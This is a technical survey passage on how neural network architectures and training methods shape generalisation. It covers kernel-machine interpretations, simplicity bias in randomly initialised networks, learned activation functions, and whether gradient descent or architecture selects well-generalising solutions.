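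The difference is larger than that reply suggests. If the coefficients may vary with x, any function f can be written as a kernel machine. For instance, with a single example x₁ and a Gaussian kernel, which is never zero, setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) makes the sum equal f(x). Training determines Domingos's coefficients, so they can't be chosen freely, but the form of the sum alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. The path kernel also depends on the training labels, because they help determine the path the weights take. A high similarity between two inputs may therefore reflect a rule the network has learned.

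Courtois and colleagues also find the varying coefficients hard to interpret, and they prefer the integral as it stood before Domingos rewrote it in his last step. They point out that the change in the network's output at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network adds up many such changes, each with a different kernel.

They then tested whether training finds an exact rule when the architecture can represent one. The input was a row of 128 pixels in which ones marked the edges of shapes, and the network had to fill in the shapes by outputting 1 wherever the number of marks so far was odd. They designed a convolutional network that could compute this rule exactly and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten marks each. Large enough versions learned the rule, with an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20 marks, twice as many as in training. Smaller versions could also represent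 the rule, but they learned it only when initialized very close to it.

The network did worse after small changes to its design. Enlarging one of the filters stopped training from converging at any size. With extra layers, the network came close to the rule, but its error grew from about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 marks to 10⁻² on rows with 20. In a two-dimensional version, a standard image network filled in new shapes almost perfectly, but on a much more complicated shape its answer overlapped the correct one by only 51%.

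Courtois and colleagues take these results as support for Domingos, since most of the networks missed the exact rule. But one architecture learned it from the same kind of examples on which closely related architectures failed. If the formula describes the failures, it describes that success equally well, so it can't explain why the others failed.

### The 2026 interpolation formulas

Domingos proved his theorem for infinitely small steps that use the whole training set, but engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes larger steps on small random batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to this method and three common refinements (momentum, RMSprop and Adam). The new formulas give the expected prediction over the random choice of batches, with a remainder that shrinks in proportion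 to the step size, or to its square root for Adam. Momentum makes past errors influence the weights for a while longer, and RMSprop and Adam rescale the gradients before the kernel compares them. The proofs require smooth activation functions, so they cover ReLU networks only as long as no unit switches on or off for any example.

The experiments show that the learned similarity can differ greatly from ordinary distance. In one, the network had to separate points on a circle from points on a disc inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a chosen point by ordinary distance came from both classes, but by the end of training most of the 100 nearest by the kernel shared the chosen point's label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training made gradients similar within each class and nearly unrelated between classes.

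Guo and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on ten printed images of each digit. It recognised 6, 7 and 9 poorly and the other digits fairly well. It tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed and handwritten images had more similar gradients. The letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to every digit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network "primarily memorizes and interpolates within the training distribution" and has little capacity to generalise beyond it.

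The printed digits support a milder conclusion. The network recognises seven of the ten fairly well without ever having seen print, so something it learned carries over to a new kind of input. The letters can't test accuracy, since a digit classifier has no correct answer for them. The link between similarity and accuracy is also partly circular, because the similarities are computed from the trained network's own gradients, and a digit it misclassifies is likely to have gradients unlike those of its class. The test used only one architecture, so it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. Guo and colleagues write that the architecture shapes the gradients and hence the path kernel.

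They argue that extrapolation fails because training can correct a network only along the directions in weight space that the gradients of its training examples cover. If a new input's gradient points partly in some other direction, no example has corrected the weights along that direction.

They demonstrate this with six ReLU units that learn y = 2x + 1 from 100 inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit outputs zero until x passes its threshold. When all the thresholds start at 1, every unit is active for part of the training data and the test error falls steadily. When one threshold starts at 2, that unit outputs zero for every training input, so its gradients are zero and training never changes it. The test error then stays higher because the unit switches on beyond x = 2 and adds the slope it had before training.

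## Which functions does an architecture favour before any training?

To separate what an architecture contributes from what the data contributes, researchers can study untrained networks. They fix an architecture, draw all its weights at random, and record the function the network computes. Repeating this many times reveals the function prior, the distribution over functions that random weights produce. This distribution is extremely uneven, so the architecture favours some ways of filling the gaps between training examples over others. The distribution's shape depends on the activation function, the size of the weights and several other parts of the design.

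### Drawing functions at random

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the method in its current form. It used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible lists. In samples of up to 10 billion random draws of the network's parameters, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or 1/(89r). If this formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10 billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

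The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by running each function's list of answers through Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a sequence and needs only a small dictionary for a repetitive one. All the high-probability functions compressed well. This result fits an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b do not depend on f. If a bias exists, the highest probability a function can have falls exponentially with its complexity, but the bound doesn't prove that a bias exists. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on more complex target functions, it made more errors on new inputs.

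*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proves that very wide ReLU networks with random weights, when they sort strings of n bits into two classes, tend to put similar strings in the same class. On average, a string differs from the nearest string in the other class by at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits, which is about 5 bits for n = 1,000. The average number of random bit flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible ones, these averages are one bit and two flips.

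The proportionality follows from a rough argument. Let Q be the variance of the network's output over random weights. Flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount with variance of about 4QF/n, where F is a constant that depends on the architecture. If the changes are independent, h flips produce a total variance of 4hQF/n. This reaches Q, which is enough to change the output's sign, when h = n/(4F). For ReLU, F is at most 1, so h is at least n/4. For tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, F can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so far fewer flips may be enough.

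A function can have a short description and still change quickly, and some functions of this kind are among the least likely under this prior. The parity function, which checks whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s, takes one line of code, but flipping any single bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues show that a random ReLU network computes it with a probability exponentially small in n.

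Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the seven-bit experiment with other settings. Among 10,000 random ReLU networks, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. With erf, an activation function shaped much like tanh, repeats became rarer as the weights grew, and at a weight variance of 4 no function appeared twice. They explain the difference by analysing infinitely wide networks. In the ReLU case, constant functions account for more than 80% of the variance of the output, so a typical draw gives nearly the same answer to every input. A 32-layer erf network with a weight variance of 4 makes every function with f(−x) = −f(x) equally likely, so it has no simplicity bias apart from that symmetry.

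Networks of ordinary width are less extreme. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examined tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units. With small weights, their prior was very close to that of ReLU networks. With weights eight times as large, the prior still favoured simple functions much more than uniform sampling would, but this weaker bias was not enough for the networks to generalise well on simple targets.

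### Measuring complexity on a grid

These experiments used yes-or-no answers and few kinds of component. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied continuous functions and compared most of the components found in modern networks. They drew weights from a standard range for starting values, sometimes multiplying them by a constant to make them larger. Each network took two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one number. Evaluating it on a 64 by 64 grid gives 4,096 outputs, which can be displayed as a greyscale image.

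The main complexity measure uses the discrete Fourier transform, which writes the image as a sum of waves. Let |f̃(k)| be the strength of the wave whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are the two entries of k, and let ‖k‖ be the length of k. The complexity of f is then

C(f) = Σₖ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|,

which is the average frequency, weighted by strength. A function that varies gently gets a low value, and one whose output changes often between similar inputs gets a high value. A second measure replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of increasing order, and averages the order. The third rounds the outputs to ten levels and applies Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely across random networks.

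Different functions can have the same average frequency. Two equally strong waves with frequencies 1 and 9 get a score of 5, and so does a single wave with frequency 5. *Neural Redshift* reports that the strengths of the frequencies in random networks always had one peak, which makes the average a reasonable summary. But the images showed that different activation functions produce distinctive patterns that none of the three measures captures.

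### What each component does

Teney and colleagues found that nearly all random ReLU networks computed functions of low complexity, at every depth and weight size they tried. Results for the other components varied widely.

| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (variants of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
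| tanh, Gaussian and sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No change |
| Layer normalisation | No longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | Close to the lowest levels, at any depth |
| Gating | Higher, and rising with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

Layer normalisation rescales the sums in each layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before they enter the activation function. Gating multiplies each unit's output by a second signal that the network computes from the same input. Residual connections keep complexity low by letting the input bypass the non-linear steps that would otherwise accumulate with depth.

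ReLU differs from the others because multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and its constant by 10 multiplies its output by 10 and leaves the shape of the function unchanged. The same change makes a sine unit's output oscillate ten times as fast, and turns a tanh unit's gentle slope into something close to a sudden step. Weights can grow during training, so the functions a sine or tanh network favours can also change as it learns.

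In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no universal simplicity bias. Each architecture favours its own level of complexity, and ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections set that level low. These components are usually credited with making training numerically stable. The paper suggests that they also became popular because their preference for simple functions suits much real-world data, which follows simple patterns.

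The newer result is more useful as a comparison of parts that engineers choose between than as evidence that an architecture can have a bad bias. Few researchers would have doubted that, and Yang and Salman had shown five years earlier that the simplicity bias depends on the activation function, the weights and the depth. The high-complexity designs are not all contrived, since tanh was once a standard activation function and gating is common in current language models.

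### A network with no preferred frequency

The most instructive example is a contrived network that Teney and colleagues built from a single layer of sine units, one for each frequency in the Fourier transform. The frequencies are fixed, and training sets only the strength and horizontal shift of each wave. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong on average, and the resulting images look like static.

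This network was trained on a 64-by-64-pixel photograph of a cameraman. The inputs were a pixel's coordinates, the output was its brightness, and the training set was a random 40% of the pixels. The network fitted those pixels perfectly but did not interpolate between them in the ordinary sense. Its predictions for the remaining pixels looked essentially random, even though most of them had training examples close by. The waves can combine in countless ways to match the known pixels, and nothing in this design favours the smooth ones.

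Networks with different standard activation functions filled the same gaps in recognisably different ways. Networks with ReLU and its variants smoothed over fine details and favoured large uniform areas. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, larger starting weights produced more high-frequency detail. The differences were even clearer when the training pixels came only from the peaks and troughs of a pattern of two crossing waves. Between these sparse points, the predictions of ReLU networks varied slowly and those of sine networks varied faster. Each comparison used the same training pixels at the same distances from the missing ones, so the different predictions must come from the architecture and the starting weights.

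A network that favours simple functions before training can still learn a complex one. *Neural Redshift* shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks returned to low complexity, whereas tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had gained. A ReLU network therefore needs precisely arranged weights to represent a complex function, and random draws almost never produce them. Training can find such weights, so an architecture's preference before training does not by itself determine which function the network learns.

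### When the target is not simple

A simplicity bias helps if the target function is simple and hurts if it isn't. Teney and colleagues tested this with sums of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network had to predict whether the sum's remainder after division by M was in the lower half of the possible remainders. The correct answer repeats each time the sum increases by M, so the function's frequency rises across the three versions of the task, which use M = 10, 7 and 4.

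A four-layer ReLU network learned only the version with M = 10. It could fit every training example in the other two versions, but failed on new sums. The researchers then tried tanh, Gaussian and sine units, and multiplied the input of each activation function by a constant, called the prefactor. Increasing the prefactor has the same effect as using larger weights. With a well-chosen prefactor, some of these networks learned all three versions. For Gaussian units, the best prefactor increased as M fell, as one would expect if harder versions need a bias towards higher frequencies.

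Like parity, these rules are short. They count as complex only because their output changes often as the inputs change, and ReLU networks are biased against functions that do this.

In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a uniform band whose shade also indicated the digit's value, except in 3% of the training images. In test images where only one of the two cues was informative, networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the shade, which is a much simpler cue than the digit's shape. Researchers call this reliance on an easy but unreliable cue shortcut learning. For tanh, Gaussian and sine units, accuracy on the digit itself was highest at an intermediate prefactor.

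The accuracy scores in this test look better than they are. Each score is 1 minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. *Neural Redshift* treats a score of 0.5 as chance, but a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72. This doesn't affect the comparison between networks, which the argument depends on.

*Neural Redshift* concludes from these experiments that a network generalises best when its architecture's preferred complexity matches the target's. A weaker claim would also explain the results, namely that an architecture only has to make simpler functions more likely than complex ones, so that training settles on the simplest function that fits the examples. ReLU networks would then fail on the remainder tasks because some smoother function also fits the training sums, and they would use the shade because it fits nearly all the images. Matching complexity is also not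 sufficient, since some activation functions failed on the remainder tasks with every prefactor. The matching claim is hard to use for prediction too, because nobody knows in advance how much training will shift the complexity of a given architecture.

### Untrained transformers

Transformers combine MLP layers with attention, which mixes information from different positions in a text. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Teney and colleagues sampled sequences from GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They gave it one random token and had it add 100 more, each time choosing the token with the highest score. The sequences were fairly repetitive, though an untrained model could just as well have produced random ones. Replacing the standard GELU units with ReLU made the sequences more repetitive, and using tanh or sine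 made them less so, as in the small networks.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that untrained transformers favour particular tokens. They fed thousands of random token sequences to untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and recorded which token each model ranked as the most likely to come next. In a model with GPT-2's design and 1.2 billion weights, a single token ranked first for up to 10.2% of the sequences. Models with different random initial weights favoured different tokens. The architecture therefore makes a favourite likely, and the random weights determine which token it is.

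The cause is an activation function that treats positive and negative sums differently. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the lists of outputs for two unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. If a unit's sum is a standard Gaussian number, its ReLU output averages 1/√(2π) and its squared output averages 1/2. Dividing the square of the average output by the average squared output gives the expected similarity of the two lists, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, as 1/π, or about 0.32. Li and colleagues prove that this similarity rises towards 1 as layers are added, if the network has no normalisation or residual connections. With tanh, positive and negative outputs cancel and the expected similarity stays at zero. The rising similarity in ReLU networks is probably also why constant functions dominated Yang and Salman's ReLU networks, since inputs that become more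 alike at every layer end up with similar outputs.

In the 12-layer transformers that Li and colleagues tested, attention alone produced no such similarity, and MLP layers alone produced a similarity of 0.25. Together they produced 0.46, because attention averages over positions, which preserves the shared direction and cancels much of the rest. Residual connections weakened the effect. The preferences remain detectable after training, and Li and colleagues use them to distinguish models that differ only in their random initialization.

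The effect is stronger in some transformers than in others. In a small model built like LLaMA-2, the most common token came first for less than 0.1% of the sequences, compared with 2.6% to 6.75% in a GPT-2 model of the same depth and width. A likely reason is LLaMA's gating, which multiplies each activation by a second signal. That signal is negative as often as it is positive, which would cancel the shared direction.

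### Choosing an activation function to suit the task

ReLU networks tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, a pattern called spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) found that replacing ReLU with a triangular bump called the Hat function removed this bias. Three ReLU units can reproduce a Hat exactly, as max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 1) + max(0, z − 2), so the replacement changed which functions were easy to learn without giving the networks any new ones.

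Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function from data. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines, and adjusted the points' heights to improve accuracy on held-out examples. Each adjustment used newly drawn weights, so the result could not depend on one lucky set of starting weights. They then froze the function and trained new networks with it in the usual way.

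For classifying small images, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which engineers had already adopted. Teney and colleagues suggest the field arrived at ReLU and GELU by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, part of what the architecture contributes today reflects the data earlier researchers used.

On other tasks, ReLU was clearly not the best choice. When the same image networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, those with learned activation functions were more accurate and computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. On modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing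 a sum by a fixed number, they reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU.

Changing the activation function changed which shortcut a network took. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a colour photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler cue, so the activation function did not fully determine the outcome.

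Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the same idea to small transformers. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the new designs learned two to three times faster and varied less between random starts. But these gains rarely carried over to other tasks, and many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not made for. In one test, where the task was to copy the input sequence, the researchers trained the weights on lengths up to 10 and the activation functions on lengths up to 15. The resulting design copied sequences of 16 to 20 tokens more accurately than the design it started from. Some of that ability came from the longer examples, which affected the final network only through its architecture.

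For ordinary text, the standard design was already close to the best this search could find. The learned functions changed the accuracy of next-token predictions on a collection of children's stories by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. The gains were relatively larger for computer code. Unlike the gains on the arithmetic tasks, they mostly carried over to other text and code. The models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that such differences may vanish with more data.

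## Does the architecture or the training method pick a solution that generalises?

A network can usually fit its training examples exactly with many different sets of weights, some of which do badly on new inputs, but training tends to find weights that do well. Perhaps the architecture makes good exact fits so much more common than bad ones that almost any training method would find a good one, or perhaps gradient descent favours them. The evidence supports a mixture of the two, with the balance depending on the network's width, depth and training details.

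### The same network can fit random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on a standard image collection whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also classified new ones well.

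*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this result was a problem for classical learning theory. The theory guarantees similar errors on training examples and new ones if a model's capacity, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels, is small compared with the number of examples. Large networks have far too much capacity for this guarantee to apply. Their training error on random labels was near zero, which would not have happened if gradient descent reached only a small, inflexible part of what the networks can represent. Their error on new images was at chance level, 90% for ten classes.

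Zhang and colleagues also switched off three techniques that engineers use to reduce memorisation: training on altered copies of the images, shrinking the weights a little at every step (weight decay), and ignoring random units during training (dropout). Accuracy on new images fell only slightly.

A function that fits its training data exactly can predict new data well even when some training labels are wrong, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and narrow spikes that fit the noise. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 of them have wrong labels, each fitted by a spike one millionth wide. The spikes then cover at most 0.1% of the interval and rarely affect a new prediction. But many other functions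 fit the same labels and lack a good smooth part, so something besides the exact fit must select this one.

### Networks found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested whether finding a solution that generalises requires gradient descent. They redrew a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. According to their slides for a talk, the network was LeNet, an early convolutional design with more than 10,000 weights. It had to tell two classes of images apart, given 2 to 32 training examples. Some settings of its weights fit all the training examples and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks were about as accurate as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to a similar loss.

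Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among weights that fit the training data exactly, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. Earlier experiments had suggested the same. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two others, and all 13 resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model. Researchers can deliberately produce exact fits that generalise badly by adding mislabelled examples to the training set. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that these solutions occupy significantly smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

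The comparison with SGD depended on matching networks by their loss. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without matching. Peleg and Hein (2024) found a further problem in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient nearly vanish as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. SGD then practically stops, often with the boundary between the classes very close to some training images.

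Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessed networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly, and SGD with the original starting weights reached 83.6%. SGD reached 96.3% when the starting weights were scaled to the size of each layer, as is standard. This scaling doesn't help guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses. They also ran SGD on guessed networks that already fitted every example, and nearly all of them improved.

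Random guessing gives a 50% error rate on this task. Selecting random networks only by how well they fit the training data removed about two thirds of that error, and SGD removed most of the rest. These proportions may not hold for larger training sets, because the number of random networks needed to find one that fits grows exponentially with the number of examples. With two classes, coin flips would label all 32 examples correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

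### Why good exact fits can outnumber bad ones

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider drawing a large, deep ReLU network's weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training examples within a small tolerance. They prove that the resulting network can generalise when a much smaller network explains the data. Nobody could carry out this draw in practice, but it depends only on the fit, so any success must come from the architecture and the data.

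Suppose a network of width w = 10 computes the true rule and the large network has width W = 1,000. Ten units in each layer of the large network can copy the small one. The other 990 can have constants so negative that their sums stay below zero, which makes ReLU output zero. Weights leading out of these 990 units multiply only zeros, so they can take any value. In each layer, the construction restricts only the 10 × 1,000 weights leading out of the copying units and the 1,000 constants, which together are about 1.1% of the layer's parameters.

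The restricted parameters must also be allowed to vary, because a set of weights with any exactly fixed value has zero volume. We let each vary within an interval that covers a share 1/q of its allowed range. With D layers, the construction then covers a share of about q^(−wWD) of all weight settings, and every network in it is good. A bad network, one that is wrong on a share t of new inputs, fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ ≤ e^(−tn). So on average, bad exact fits make up at most e^(−tn) of all weight settings. This is less than the share of good networks once tn is well above wWD ln q, so the error of a random exact fit is at most about (wWD ln q)/n.

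Small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so copying a deeper network may require narrower intervals. In the general case, this makes ln q proportional to the small network's depth d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error bound is then of order wdWD/n. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1000 and D = 10, that is 300,000/n. A bound proportional to the large network's total number of weights, about W²D, would be 10 million/n.

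These figures compare how the bounds scale and don't predict how many examples a network needs. With ten inputs, all inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, ln q in Madhow and Wang's full formula can reach 72 for this example. The guarantee then requires over 7 million examples, multiplied by a further constant. The bound also grows with the size of the large network. It can explain why surplus units do less harm than classical theory suggests, but not why larger networks often do better.

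The theorem assumes that all labels are correct, that the small network matches the true rule to within half the tolerance on every possible input, and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Madhow and Wang extend it to the case where an adversary changes m of the n labels by a limited amount. The bound then grows to order W(wD + m)d/n, and the large network needs extra width and a wider range of allowed weights. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, about m/D per layer, to fit the changed labels. This resembles benign overfitting, but the guarantee is weak for wide networks. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound includes Wd times that share. For W = 1000 and d = 3, the bound exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, unless fewer than one label in 3,000 is wrong.

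The method builds on work by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who, according to Madhow and Wang, proved a similar result for weights that can take only finitely many values. In that setting, exact copies of the small network have positive probability, and the proof can work by counting them.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion under stricter assumptions. It proves that weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data exactly have zero generalization error once the number of examples exceeds the dimension of the weight space minus the dimension of the set of correct weights. Each example adds an equation that removes a dimension from the set of remaining incorrect fits, until that set has fewer dimensions than the set of correct weights. For example, the model f(x)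 = abx has two weights, and the weights that compute y = 2x form the curve ab = 2. The weight space has dimension 2 and the curve has dimension 1, so the theorem guarantees zero error with two examples, though one is enough here.

For a network of width 1000 that learns from one of width 10 with the same depth, the threshold is about 10,000 examples per layer, nearly the same as the count of restricted weights in *Deep lifts*. The theorem requires noiseless labels and analytic activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. A ReLU network can add a small bump between two examples and leave the function unchanged everywhere else, which is impossible for an analytic function. For networks without activation functions, Yoshida and colleagues find a threshold that doesn't grow with the size of the large network, but we learn little from this because that many noiseless examples already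 determine a linear function.

### What gradient descent adds

Zhang and colleagues had suggested that gradient descent itself favours good solutions. In linear regression with at least as many weights as examples, gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one example with input (2, 1) and label 5. Every gradient step adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights, so training from (0, 0) ends at (2, 1). Training from (−1, 2), where the output for this example is also 0, ends at (1, 3). Both solutions fit the example, but they predict 1 and 3 for the new input (0, 1). Training doesn't change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all the example inputs. Which functions have small weights depends on the architecture.

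Another proposal is that training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the link between flatness and generalisation as fairly robust, despite known counterexamples. But flat regions also take up more volume, so choosing weights at random would favour them too. We therefore can't infer from a trained network's flatness alone that gradient descent favours flat regions.

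The spectral bias of ReLU networks also comes from both the architecture and the training. When the tangent kernel stays fixed, the training error splits into independent patterns, and each shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on the kernel and the pattern. After time 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has lost more than 99% of its error, while one with λ = 0.01 has lost only 5%. ReLU kernels generally have larger values of λ for slowly varying patterns, so stopping training early leaves out much of the fine detail, including noise, which matters for image generators. Gradient descent reduces the error faster for patterns with larger λ, but the architecture sets the values of λ, which is why replacing ReLU with the Hat function could remove the bias.

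Peleg and Hein separated the two influences by changing the network's size. They compared guessing with SGD on pairs of digits from MNIST and on birds and ships from CIFAR-10, using LeNet, an MLP and a small residual network. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guessed networks stayed about as accurate, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessed networks worse, and networks trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this finding to small training sets, since deep networks often do very well with more data.

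*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler problem that can be analysed mathematically, reconstructing a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few underlying patterns. The network is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them.

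| Task and method | Wider network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| Small image tasks, guessing | About the same | Worse |
| Small image tasks, SGD | Better | Worse or the same |
| Low-rank tables, guessing | Worse, down to chance | Better, up to perfect |
| Low-rank tables, gradient descent | Good | Good |

A rough argument explains the results for guessing. In a very wide random product, the entries of the table behave like independent random numbers, so measuring some of them gives no information about the others. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so depth makes low-rank tables more likely before any measurement. The proof for width covers linear, tanh and sine activations but not ReLU, and the proof for depth covers only networks without an activation function. Even so, the result for width is a proven case where fitting the data is not enough and gradient descent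 is necessary. It is compatible with *Deep lifts*, whose guarantee also no longer holds if the width keeps growing while the number of examples stays fixed.

### Does training erase the starting point?

In the two-weight example, training preserved part of the starting weights indefinitely. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether this also happens in image networks. They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales of random starting weights, with ten random seeds for each setting.

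With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, networks at every scale of starting weights reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training set. Accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. With Adam, the gap was 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, reduced the gap to 0.0 points and reached 94.2% accuracy.

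Das and colleagues conclude that the bias of a trained network is the bias of its architecture after training has filtered it. But their experiment changed only the scale of the starting weights, and the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums across a batch of examples. In such networks, making a normalised layer's weights larger hardly changes the function it computes, but it makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. The poor results with large starting weights are therefore probably due more to ineffective training than to a bias towards different functions. The experiment shows that two networks with the same architecture can both fit the training data exactly and still differ by 26 points in accuracy, but it doesn't show that good training removes the architecture's bias.

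### Why should simple functions be the true ones?

Many explanations of generalisation end with the claim that networks learn the simplest function that fits the data, and that simple functions predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the second part of this claim lacks support. Classical theory justifies a preference for small classes of functions, because a bad function is unlikely to fit many examples by luck if there are few candidates. The proof works equally well for a small class of very complicated functions. The newer explanations instead rely on a preference for individual functions that are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties. They think that calling this preference Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

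Simplicity also depends on how one describes a function. The family sin(αx) has one adjustable number, α, yet its capacity is infinite, because for suitably placed points, every set of yes-or-no labels has a value of α that matches it.

A learner's preference for some rules over others can't help if every rule is equally likely to be true. In the earlier example with seven yes-or-no inputs, suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for 100 of the 128 possible combinations. Among all the rules that agree with those answers, exactly half give "yes" on any remaining combination. A learner can beat chance only if some rules are more likely than others and it tends to favour the more likely ones.

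Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify a preference for simplicity. The first is to assume that the world is simple in general, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is to point to the way people collect and standardise data, which may leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. For example, Batterman and Woodward argue that real images have characteristic statistical structure that deep networks can exploit. The experiments by Teney and colleagues favour such local assumptions, since ReLU's bias suited image classification but failed on sums with remainders.

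*Deep lifts* requires that some network much smaller than the one in use reproduce the true rule, which is a narrower condition than simplicity in general. If the smallest such network is as wide as the large one, the advantage disappears. Random labels follow no rule, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The condition is also stronger than smoothness. For functions of ten inputs known only to have two bounded derivatives, Madhow and Wang's bound on the average error falls as n^(−1/11), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data.

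A rule that a small network can compute may still be hard for gradient descent to find. A ReLU network with one short hidden layer can compute the remainder rules from the previous section, because the answer depends only on the sum and switches back and forth as the sum grows. By Madhow and Wang's theorem, a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data exactly would therefore learn these rules, given enough examples. The trained ReLU networks failed on two of the three. Their training sets may have been too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so we can't conclude that a random choice would have succeeded where gradient descent failed.

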